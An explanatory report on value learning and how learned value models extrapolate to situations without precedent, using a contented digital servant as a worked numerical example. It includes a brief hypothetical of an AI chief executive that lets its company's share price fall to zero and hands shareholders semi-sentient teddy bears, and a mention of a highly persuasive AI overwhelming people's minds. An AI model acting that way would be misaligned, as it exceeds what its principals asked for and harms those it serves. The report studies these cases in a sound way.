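# How learned models of context-bound human values behave in situations without precedent

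## What is a context-bound model of values, and when does it meet a case without precedent?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to build systems that learn what people value and act on it. Researchers took it up because nobody can write down human values as a complete set of instructions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a machine acts on its program, which may poorly match what its designers intended. As a remedy, Soares examined having the system learn what to value from labelled examples.

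A system of this kind is called a value learner. Its value model is the part that scores situations or actions by how good people would find them. Some value models are separate components. For example, a company training a chatbot may fit one neural network to human ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this network scores highly. In other systems, the scoring is implicit in what the system tends to choose.

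Either sort of model will produce a score or a choice for almost any situation described to it, such as a brain copied imperfectly into a computer, a mind built to enjoy servitude, or a treaty dividing up the galaxies. It is much less clear whether people's past choices and ratings contain an answer for such cases. Human values may consist of responses that developed around particular kinds of situation. If so, the human record could lack an answer for a new kind of situation even though the model still produces one.

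### What the learner learns from

A learner's training cases are the situations it learned from, together with the choices people made in them or the ratings and descriptions people gave. Choices are the classic source. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what a person does and infers the goals that would make the behaviour sensible. AI companies now also publish constitutions and specifications, which set out the values a model should have, and train models to follow them. *Mapping the Space of LLM Values*, a May 2026 research note, says that researchers still have a limited understanding of how models generalise from this kind of training. A model could adopt the listed values without adopting unlisted ones in the same spirit.

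Even in everyday situations, behaviour can be ambiguous evidence of what a person wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Background knowledge helps here, because a learner that already has information that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably made a mistake.

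De Font-Reaulx represents a person's values as a function V, which gives each outcome a number for how the person would judge it if they encountered it. Over a lifetime, the person reveals only a part of V, called S. The learner builds its own model, V′. Even if V′ matches V perfectly on every outcome in S, it could still differ from V on the outcomes outside S. There are many such outcomes, from a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had to run from, to catastrophes and technologies that do not yet exist. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem and observes that it grows with the power of the system. A program that picks the next song only needs to be right about songs, but a system with more than human abilities needs to be right about everything it could bring about.

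The definition of V assumes there is a fact about how a person would judge an outcome on meeting it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher whose work supplies much of this subject's vocabulary, questions this in *Models of Preferences in Distant Situations*. In his example, X is not poor and predicts that a poor X would put saving ahead of consumption, but a poor X would actually do the reverse. There is also no single poor X, because medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment could each leave X with different preferences. With poverty, a learner can at least ask people who have experienced it.

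### Two pictures of the same data

All these choices and ratings may record many separate responses, each specific to its own kind of situation, or they may all be partial evidence of a single underlying thing.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a detailed version of the first picture. The economist's notion of preference maps the state of the person and the world to a choice. Sotala objects that this ignores the process that produces the choice, which matters a great deal. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently pointed at the five. A learner that took the choice at face value would conclude that they like having fewer treats.

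Sotala's replacement borrows from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards. The theory distinguishes reward, the immediate signal, from value, the future reward an agent can expect from its current state. No animal can learn the value of every state of the world individually, so it has to group states that lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that concepts do this grouping, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept, which psychologists call its affect, represents at least part of the value. On this view, a human value is a concept that has acquired good or bad feeling from past rewards, to the point that people care about it for its own sake.

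That feeling changes with context. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but rats deprived of salt want it even before they have tasted it in that state, and like it when they do. A person walking alone at night starts to see the surroundings as either dangerous or safe, and a route that is comfortable by day becomes unpleasant. Feeling also spreads from one situation to the next. Someone with a fear of snakes refuses a trip to the zoo, and later grows anxious about any occasion that might lead to an invitation there.

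Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is based on the same idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Enough of these episodes form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who likes juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, go and find it, and keep track of where it might be.

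In this report, context-bound values are responses tied to kinds of situation, with no single standard behind them that applies everywhere. Some proposals for value learning include the context in the data. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a "moral graph" whose entries each hold a context and two values, the second of which participants considered wiser in that context. Armstrong works with "partial preferences", which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* explains as simple statements that A is better than B, each attached to the mental model the person was using at the time.

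Sotala's evidence supports less than the full definition. The examples of rats and dark streets show that feelings depend on circumstances, but this is compatible with having one stable standard. Someone who wants water more when thirsty has not changed standards. Sotala also calls the proposal preliminary, concedes that it is not specific enough to yield new predictions, and leaves out the less emotional reasoning that other psychologists have found in moral judgment.

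A context-bound response can extend to situations no one has met, provided they clearly belong to the kind that triggers it. Sotala quotes a passage from the emotion researchers Roseman and Smith about a man who longs to clone himself and believes he has lost the chance. He will feel sad, although nobody has suffered that particular loss before, because he sees it as the loss of something he valued. Problems arise when it is unclear which kind a new situation belongs to.

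The rival picture is the latent-variable view. A latent variable is a quantity that people can't observe directly but infer from its effects, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. On this view, one stable set of values lies behind people's varied judgments, and a learner could in principle infer it and apply it anywhere. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for something close to this in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. When people say things like "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", Wentworth and Lorell take them to be describing a belief about their own values that experience corrected. They propose that rewards are the evidence for such beliefs. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they compare the brain's reward signals to the only screen through which people see their values.

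Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a diner eating escamoles. The diner finds them delicious and thinks better of them, then learns that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, and thinks worse of them. Learning that they are healthy raises the diner's estimate again. On reflection, the diner decides that the disgust came from a built-in aversion to insects and is weak evidence of what he or she really values, so discounts it. Wentworth and Lorell treat these steps as successive pieces of evidence about one quantity, the true worth of escamoles to this person. A defender of context-bound values would describe the same meal as separate responses to a taste, an image and a thought about health, followed by a response to the conflict among them, and would see no need to assume a true worth.

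*Broad Picture of Human Values* presents a stronger view than the latent-variable one, in which a utility function, a numerical scale of how good things are, stays the same across lifetimes and cultures while behaviour and stated preferences change. De Font-Reaulx defends a weaker view, in which most values serve more basic ones. He grants that most values are highly contextual, but claims that one can often work out a new value from others already known. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which nearly everyone cares about.

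Even a single, stable set of values may have gaps. *The Pointers Problem*, also by Wentworth, points out that people care about things in their picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and that parts of this picture may be wrong. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person, because the value, though sincere and perhaps perfectly stable, may have no meaning outside their picture of the world.

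In everyday cases, it makes little practical difference whether a learner is built on the latent-variable view or the context-bound view, since either can fit the same training cases. The difference matters in cases unlike those in training, where there is still a fact for the learner to get right on the latent-variable view, but there may be none on the context-bound view until people form a new response.

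### Three ways for a case to be new

Machine-learning researchers usually sort test cases into those drawn from the same source as the training data and those from outside it. *Broadening the Training Set for Alignment* calls this division too broad, and it also misses the differences that matter for values. In *By Default, Avoid Ambiguous Distant Situations*, Armstrong measures distance in moral terms and says that ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is, even for people living in China now. A setting can have spaceships and blasters while loyalty, cruelty and theft mean what they do for us.

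Much novelty is harmless in this way, because existing concepts cover the new facts. Theft by drone, for example, is still theft. Armstrong uses the phrase "today's world—with lasers!" for a future that has spaceships and uploaded minds but keeps present-day morality intact. Such cases can still surprise a learner. In *Beyond the Human Training Distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive, trained to raise its company's share price, that lets the price fall to zero and gives the shareholders something else instead. Nobody expected the plan, but we can judge this part of it without new moral thinking, by comparing what the shareholders gained with what they lost.

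In other cases, one concept splits into several. "Temperature" once covered both how hot a day feels and whatever makes water boil. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong explains that this concept has been replaced by at least two others, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the felt sensation, which belongs to neuroscience. He calls this model splintering, which happens when the concepts someone used to frame a goal stop fitting the world because features that used to occur together no longer do. An instruction to "keep the temperature pleasant" works well until the physical quantity no longer matches the sensation.

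Law has long dealt with splintered concepts. Sotala recounts how American law once gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. Aeroplanes made every transcontinental flight a possible trespass, so the law had to separate owning land from controlling the sky above it, which had never been necessary before. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses that this was because the narrower concept of ownership took little away from landowners and opened up a new way to travel. A learner that had stored only the preference "ownership extends upwards indefinitely", without the reasons for it, could not have reached that judgment.

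The digital servant is a harder case of the same problem. Suppose that engineers create a digital mind, one that runs on a computer, either by copying a brain or by building it from scratch. It sincerely wants to serve and is happy doing so. Slavery ordinarily combines several things that people object to: the slave is unwilling, suffers, cannot leave, and belongs to somebody else. This servant is willing and does not suffer, but somebody still owns it. Armstrong notes that some judgments still hold. People are sure that they do not want to be slaves themselves, and there seems little point in freeing a being that wants to stay. Other questions no longer have clear answers, such as whether anyone should alter the servant's desires, or should have created it at all.

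Commenters on Armstrong's post compared the purpose-built servant to an existing person whom a wizard brainwashes into willing slavery. Most people would want to undo the brainwashing. Armstrong replied that the victim had earlier wishes about their future self, which a reversal would partly satisfy, whereas the servant has no earlier self. One commenter answered that people also have wishes about their descendants and other sentient beings, and asked why those should count for less, but the discussion ended without agreement.

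That leaves cases where people have no settled judgment, which Armstrong calls morally underdefined situations. The AI chief executive's case is one of these once its whole plan is known. It gave the shareholders semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and personal assistants. Armstrong built the story to draw the reaction "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". The situation lies outside what he calls the human training distribution, the range of real and imagined situations about which people have at least vague preferences.

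Splintering often produces this condition. One example is a lossy brain emulation, a computer copy of a person's mind that loses something in the copying. The copy might forget everything more than a year old and have only stored pictures and videos of its earlier life. Its personality might have shifted slightly, in a direction its friends rather like. It is then unclear whether the original person survived. In ordinary life, a living body, a continuous memory and a recognisable character end at about the same time, so "survival" covers all three. The copy can lose one and keep another. Armstrong allows that a world of such copies might have lost human flourishing entirely, however familiar they seem.

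But the two conditions are distinct. A concept can splinter without leaving people permanently at a loss, as the aeroplane question shows, since Congress settled it. People can also be at a loss when the individual words keep their usual meanings. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one whose lives are excellent. Adding up welfare favours the enormous population if it is large enough, a result known as the repugnant conclusion. "Population" and "welfare" mean the same as ever here, but the everyday idea of a better world doesn't clearly settle the question at this scale, because no one has ever had to trade so much quality of life for so many lives.

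Dividing outer space among nations, companies or future generations is a similar case. Rules exist for inheritance and for fishing grounds, but nobody knows whether they apply to galaxies. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argued against steering towards any particular utopia, because people know too little about what the best future would be, and trying to fix today's best guess forever could make its errors permanent.

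### Cases that people have read about and nobody has lived

Several of these examples have precedents in fiction and philosophy. J. K. Rowling's house elves enjoy drudgery. Douglas Adams wrote a cow-like animal that recommends its own liver to diners, and *Doctor Who* has the Ood, whom one character calls a basic slave race. Philosophers have published on population size and on copied minds for decades. Language models are trained on much of this writing, so the digital servant may have many precedents in their training data.

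It therefore helps to distinguish two kinds of precedent. A situation has lived precedent if people have been in it, acted, and formed judgments from what happened. It has textual precedent if people have written about it. Poverty has both kinds, while the willing digital servant has only textual precedent. From here on, an unprecedented situation is one that lacks lived precedent and in which familiar moral concepts no longer clearly apply.

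Textual precedent has some value. Stories and thought experiments provoke real feelings, and Armstrong counts imagined situations as part of the human training distribution. In *Value Generalisation 2: The Missing Hole in AIs' Abilities* (2026), he says language models are good at drawing on the philosophical literature to compare how different value systems would treat a case. In the discussion below that post, he adds that most skills, including social and business skills, cannot be learned from books alone, although books often help.

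Sotala's account that values get their feeling from rewards gives a further reason for caution, because no one who writes or reads a story about house elves has ever owned one, been one, or watched a society adjust to them over thirty years. The texts also contain conflicting views. In Adams's restaurant scene, Arthur finds it heartless to eat an animal that invites him to, while Zaphod thinks it better than eating one that objects. In a piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry Potter holds that whoever created the house elves was unspeakably evil, but also that Hermione is wrong to deny them the work they were made to enjoy. A model trained on these passages has learned that people disagree about willing servants, but not which view prevails.

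### Four familiar cases and a new one

An example with invented numbers shows how different learners handle a case like the servant's. Suppose a learner sees lives described by only two features, contentment and control over one's own life, and has four training cases.

| Case | Contentment | Control over one's life | Value people give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar life A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar life B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
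| Familiar life C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Familiar life D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contented digital servant | 10 | 0 | none yet |

In the four familiar lives, contentment and control are always equal. The example deliberately exaggerates how closely they are linked. In real lives the two tend to rise together, but some people with little control are cheerful and some with a great deal are miserable. The servant, at (10, 0), is more contented than anyone in the training cases and has no control over its life.

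## How does a learner fall back on the nearest familiar case?

A learner can score the contented servant by finding the familiar life most like it and copying that life's value. This is the simplest form of the nearest-case default. The servant is at (10, 0), and its straight-line distance is 9.06 from life A, 8.25 from B, 7.62 from C and 7.21 from D. D is the nearest, so the servant gets D's value, 4.

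That rates the servant as highly as the best life in the data, even though the resemblance is weak. A and D, the two familiar lives that differ most, are only 4.24 apart, so the servant is much further from D than A is. The calculation still gives 4 because some case is always the nearest, however far away it is.

### Averaging over similar cases

Many learners use every case they have, and let the similar ones count for more:

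V(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ)·vᵢ / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new case, each xᵢ is a training case, and vᵢ is the value people gave that case. The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks as two cases get further apart. Nadaraya and Watson each published the method in 1964. The *Attention Pooling* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning presents it as an improvement on the plain average, which does not depend on the new case.

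A common choice of k is exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between two cases and h is a width that sets how quickly similarity fades. With a width of 3, life C counts 72 per cent as much as D towards the servant's score, B counts 41 per cent and A 19 per cent, and the score comes to 3.09. A width of 1 gives 3.95, and a width of 10 gives 2.56. The score approaches the nearest neighbour's 4 as the width shrinks towards zero, and approaches 2.5, the plain average of the four lives' scores, as the width grows.

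The score stays between 1 and 4 at any width, because the weights are positive and add up to one, which keeps the result within the range of the values in the data. If people would, on reflection, find a contented slave's life worse than any of the four, this learner cannot represent that.

Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, use the same rule in their attention layers, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* explains. But a transformer learns its measure of similarity, and it averages pieces of the text it is processing, whereas Nadaraya and Watson averaged training cases. The shared formula therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot judges a new moral case by looking up old ones.

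### What counts as near

Ordinary distance gives a point of contentment the same weight as a point of control. If only control counted, life A would become the nearest case, because the servant has 0 points of control, A has 1, and D has 4. The servant's score would then fall from 4 to 1.

Let w be the weight on the squared difference in contentment, with the weight on control held at 1. The nearest case is D when w is above 0.54, C when it is between 0.33 and 0.54, B when it is between 0.18 and 0.33, and A when it is below 0.18. Changing w alone can therefore make the nearest-neighbour rule return any of the four values in the data.

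The choice of units can set this weight without anyone noticing. If a researcher records contentment on a scale that halves every figure, the servant moves to (5, 0) and the nearest neighbour is then B. The score becomes 2, although nothing about anyone's life has changed.

Choosing which features count, and how much, is therefore a value judgment. One person may say the servant's life is like D's because both are happy, while another says it is like A's because neither the servant nor A has much say in what happens. They can agree on every fact about the servant and still disagree about what makes a life good.

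A defender of value learning could reply that nobody has to choose the weights, because the learner can infer them from more varied data. Suppose a fifth training case describes a cheerful resident of an institution where the staff decide everything, with contentment 4 and control 1, and people value that life at 1. The resident is 6.08 from the servant, closer than D is, so the learner now gives the servant a score of 1 even with ordinary distance. If people had valued the resident's life at 4, the servant would have scored 4. Either way, the judgment about control comes from people, so the designer does not have to supply it.

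The reply works for the recorded features. But the resident presumably had wishes before entering the institution, while the servant has no earlier self, and people may think this difference is decisive. A learner whose data record only contentment and control can't take the difference into account, however many residents the data include.

### A theory of choice by past cases

The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a general account of choice on similarity. Standard expected utility theory asks a person to list the possible states of the world and give each a probability, which is hard to do in a wholly unfamiliar situation. *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995) starts from a memory of cases instead. Each case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. Faced with a new problem p, the person scores each available act by how well it turned out before:

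U(a) = Σ s(p, q)·u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the person chose a. Here s measures how similar each remembered problem is to the current one, and u is the utility of the result. Because this is a sum and not an average, zero marks the person's aspiration level, a result that leaves them neither happy nor sad, and an act with no history scores zero.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found that last feature implausible. In their example, Ms. A is house-hunting and considers a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned another. Because she has never lived in this house, the original formula gives it a value of zero, the same as a house in a part of town she doesn't know. They therefore compared pairs of problem and act instead of problems alone, replacing s(p, q) with s((p, a), (q, b)). Driving on the left in New York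 can then be similar to driving on the right in London, presumably because both put the driver on the wrong side of the road.

To apply the revised formula to a digital mind, suppose its owner is deciding whether to pause it overnight and remembers three cases. One set of similarities below is based on what the thing is made of, and the other on whether it seems to have feelings. The numbers are invented.

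| Remembered act | Utility of the result | Similarity by material | Similarity by feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a computer overnight | +2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shutting a dog in a shed overnight | −3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Locking an employee in the office overnight | −8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Score for pausing the digital mind** | | **+0.7** | **−8.0** |

Leaving the mind running scores zero if it resembles nothing in the owner's memory. Given the same memories and utilities, an owner who judges resemblance by material pauses the mind, while one who judges by feelings leaves it running.

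Because the score is a sum, it also depends on the number of cases. Each further evening of switching off a computer adds 0.2 to the score in the right-hand column. Once the owner remembers 42 such evenings, pausing the digital mind scores above zero, even for someone who considers it far more like an employee than a computer. The formula depends on a condition Gilboa and Schmeidler call additivity, which means that if two sets of results each favour one act over another, the two sets combined must also favour it. They concede that this condition fails in some reasonable examples. Moral judgment may be one of them, since a long record of harmless computer shutdowns is poor evidence about a being that might mind being paused.

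Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the similarity function from which acts a person would prefer under various imagined histories of results. They proved that if these preferences satisfy additivity and a few other conditions, a set of similarity numbers reproduces them, and that this set is essentially unique when there are at least four acts to choose from. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, derived similarity and utility together from the same preferences. A learner that recovered only a person's utilities would therefore still lack the similarity function, which also helps determine the person's choices.

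A similarity judgment can be mostly a prediction rather than a moral view. When Ms. A thinks two houses are alike, she is mostly predicting how much she would enjoy living in the second. The servant example leaves little to predict, because it specifies how contented the servant is and how little control it has. The similarity judgment in that case is mostly a view about what matters.

The theorem derives similarities from the person's preferences among the acts available in the new problem, but in an unprecedented situation those preferences are missing. Case-based decision theory can describe how someone with a settled sense of similarity would treat a digital mind, but it can't determine which similarities anyone should have.

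### A tool, a pet or an employee

Copying the nearest familiar case works well when the new case differs from it only in ways that don't matter, as theft by drone differs from ordinary theft. Most new situations are probably like this, so copying is a reasonable starting point.

A digital mind may differ from every familiar case in important ways. If the nearest case is a tool, such as a spreadsheet program, the owner may copy, alter or delete the mind at will, and its contentment does not matter. If the nearest case is a pet, cruelty is wrong, but the owner may still buy it, sell it and decide when its life should end.

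Treating the servant as an employee seems more respectful, since employees have wages and the right to resign, but the servant has no wish to resign and may have nothing to spend wages on. Ordinary ideas about employment also don't cover a worker whose employer can run a thousand copies of it and delete all but one a few days later. Each comparison is partly right, but a learner that settles on one will apply all its rules, including those whose reasons no longer hold.

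### When nothing familiar is near

The similarity-weighted average always gives its full weight to the training cases, however remote they are, because it divides by the sum of the similarities. A Gaussian process, another standard statistical method, has no such division. It begins with a guess that applies before any data come in, the prior mean m, and uses the training cases to correct it:

V(x) = m + Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ)

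The method chooses each αᵢ so that the formula fits the known values. Far from the data, every k(x, xᵢ) is close to zero, so the corrections vanish and only m is left. With a kernel of width 1, the servant's similarity to life D is about five trillionths. If the modeller sets m to zero, a common choice, the servant scores almost exactly 0, lower than any familiar life. If m is the average of the data, the score is 2.5. The similarity-weighted average, with the same kernel and the same four lives, gave 3.95.

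*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a work of physics, fits a Gaussian process to fifteen points between −1 and 1. Well outside that range, the predictions fall back to zero, the prior mean. Their uncertainty also grows farther from the data, which is why *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) describes the behaviour as conservative. But the fallback value is the modeller's assumption and carries no information about the new case.

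*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) tries to improve on this by learning the prior mean and the kernel from many earlier examples of the same kind of process, so that extrapolation follows patterns seen before. It works well on time series and learning curves, which have plenty of past examples. To do the same for values, it would need many cases in which people met a new kind of situation and came to a settled view, as Americans did with aeroplanes over private land. Some such cases exist, but probably far fewer than there are learning curves.

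### Networks that drift towards one answer

Deep neural networks can fall back on a default that nobody programmed. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. They tested the networks on altered versions of the same tasks, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, or patients from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier couldn't tell the difference, and 1 meant that it always could.

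As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved towards a single constant answer. The pattern held for transformers as well as for older image networks, and for three different loss functions, the formulas that penalise errors during training. The constant was usually close to what Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of training cases and the yᵢ are their correct answers. f* is the best single answer a network could give without using its input. If the loss is the squared error, f* is the mean of the training answers, which is 2.5 for the four lives. A network that falls back in this way would give the servant about the same score as a galaxy, rather than treating the servant like life D or life A.

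Kang and colleagues trace the effect to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a fixed amount, the bias. The weights respond strongly to patterns found in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The researchers calculated what their networks would output with no signal at a late layer, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

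Whether this fallback is cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible response to an image: +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any one class earns an average of −3.5 over the training data, so the fallback favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, which learned only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

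Images altered to fool a network were an exception, and pushed its outputs away from the constant. So did one kind of speckled noise on photographs of faces, which made an age-estimating network give higher estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Something similar could happen with the servant. Its situation as a whole is unfamiliar, but a value model may have learned to reward contentment, and the servant has far more of it than anyone in the training cases.

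Language models are first pretrained on a great deal of text, then finetuned on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, that such a model's fallback matches the answers in its *unfamiliar* finetuning examples, those that call for knowledge it did not pick up in pretraining, much more closely than it matches the overall average.

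They showed this with reward models, the kind of value model that scores a chatbot's answers, built on Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. They trained the models to give factually correct answers a score of 1 and wrong ones 0. One model's finetuning data had only correct answers among the unfamiliar examples, and another's had only wrong ones. In both datasets, half of the familiar examples were correct. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0.

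If this carries over to values, a few odd examples in a value model's finetuning data could matter a great deal. If the model could make little sense of those cases, and raters happened to approve of what was done in them, it might approve of anything else it can make little sense of. This extrapolates from trivia questions, where "unfamiliar" means that the model lacks a fact. A willing digital servant is unprecedented in a different way, since language models have been trained on text about many of them.

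### Networks that continue in a straight line

Other networks, such as ReLU networks, extrapolate in nearly straight lines instead of settling on a constant. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple networks of this kind on various curves. Outside the training range, the predictions almost immediately became straight lines along any direction leading away from the origin, and a fitted line accounted for more than 99 per cent of their variation. For very wide two-layer networks, the researchers also proved that the slope approaches a constant.

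A network like this gets distant cases right only if the true relationship is a straight line too. Xu and colleagues found that it fails on squares, cosines and square roots. Square roots are relevant to values because they are a standard way to model diminishing returns. If each extra point of contentment adds less to a life than the one before, a straight line will overrate the lives of very contented people.

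Even when the true relationship is a straight line, a network may not recover it. Xu and colleagues proved that it will if the training cases extend in every direction from the origin. Errors grew when they held one feature constant in training or restricted it to one side of zero. Their example of missing feature combinations is a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts. The four familiar lives are an extreme case of this, since they all lie on the single line where contentment equals control.

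A straight-line learner at least continues the pattern along that line. It would score a life at (40, 40) as 40, where the nearest-neighbour rule gives 4 and a learner that reverts to the average gives 2.5. The servant lies off the line, so the score depends on how the learner weights contentment and control. If it gives them equal weight, the servant scores 5, already higher than any familiar life. If it counts only contentment, the servant scores 10. The four lives fit both weightings equally well.

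### Which pattern to expect

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that each finding is correct for a different kind of network. A network with few inputs, an unrestricted numerical output and no internal rescaling of its signals tends to extrapolate in a straight line. A network that outputs probabilities can't do this, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. When a network has many inputs, as with images, its output for a very unfamiliar input tends to depend on little but its bias terms.

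Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, strongly affects how a network behaves outside its training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Networks without layer normalisation continued the trend they had reached at the edge of the data. With a single such layer anywhere in the network, the output soon levelled off. The researchers also proved that in infinitely wide networks, one such layer keeps the expected output within a finite limit for any set of training data. Transformers normally include steps of this kind, so the output of a value model built on one is more likely to level off than to keep rising or falling.

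A network's predictions can level off far from the average. Rocha and colleagues trained a network on the curve x² between −3 and 3, where the highest value is 9. It used sigmoid units, whose output has an upper and a lower limit. Outside that range, its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) also reports unpredictable behaviour outside the training data among 100 small networks trained from different random starting points.

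Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant in some respects more dangerous than the other main pattern, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling score than one far off the scale. They would probably question a value model that scored the servant at 500, but a score of 2.5 looks like a considered judgment that the servant's life is about average, even if the network has made almost no use of the facts about it.

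## Why do models that agree on familiar cases disagree on new ones?

A straight-line learner could fit the four familiar lives equally well whether it scored the contented servant at 5 or at 10. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when many models fit the training cases equally well but give different answers elsewhere.

The table shows four simple value models that fit the familiar lives. It also includes the cheerful institution resident.

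| How the model scores a life | Lives A, B, C, D | Institution resident (4, 1) | Digital servant (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Control alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Lower of the two | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |

All the models fit the familiar lives without error, and testing them on another ordinary life, say at (2.5, 2.5), would not distinguish them either. But depending on the model, the servant's life scores far higher than any familiar life or lower than all of them.

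Each model also resembles a view that people hold. Counting only contentment is close to hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Counting only control makes a good life depend entirely on running it oneself. Averaging the two lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other, while taking the lower score treats both as essential.

Infinitely many other models fit the training cases. If a model V matches those cases and a function g equals zero on all of them, then V + g matches them too. For the four lives, g could be a × (contentment − control), where a is any number. Adding this to the average gives the servant a score of 5 + 10a, which is 15 if a is 1 and −5 if a is −1. Any score is possible with the right choice of a. In arbitrary extrapolation, accidents of the model, such as its random starting weights, determine a score that the human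 data leave open.

A million more lives with equal contentment and control would not help distinguish the models, because g is zero on those lives too. A single unusual life can help a great deal. For example, if people value the resident's life at 1, that rules out contentment alone and the average, and the two models left in the table both give the servant 0. But a learner could also score lives by control when contentment is 5 or less, and by contentment when it is higher. This model fits all five cases and gives the servant 10. It looks contrived, though someone might sincerely believe that bliss beyond anything humans have felt would matter more than control.

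Contentment and control do not match exactly in real lives, so real data would rule out more models. Suppose they differ by at most one point in any real life. A model that uses contentment alone and one that uses the average of the two would then differ by at most half a point on real lives, but by five points on the servant. With enough ratings, a researcher could detect the half-point difference if the raters' errors were random. But if raters tended to rate cheerful people half a point too high, more ratings would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong model.

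The same thing can happen with rules that people hold firmly. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) asks whether it is wrong to have a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with, and whether it is wrong to brainwash people into total obedience. Most people would say no to the first and yes to the second. The two judgments have never conflicted, because no human can overwhelm most other people's minds in ten minutes of friendly talk. A much more persuasive AI might. A learner could have inferred that influence is harmful because of its method, such as threats or confinement, or because of its effect on the listener. Both rules fit past human cases, but the first would allow the AI's conversation and the second would forbid it.

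### Moral theories at the extremes

Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* applies this argument to how people learn words. A child hears her father say that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy, and her mother say that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. After enough examples, she knows the word "happy". Then someone asks her who is happier, a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion, or a Costa Rican who rates his life lower but feels more positive emotion. She will have an opinion, although nothing she learned settles the question. Alexander guesses that random variation in her starting point determines her answer.

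Which countries count as happiest depends on how researchers define happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Two people with slightly different concepts of happiness could still agree on 99.9 per cent of everyday questions and never notice the difference.

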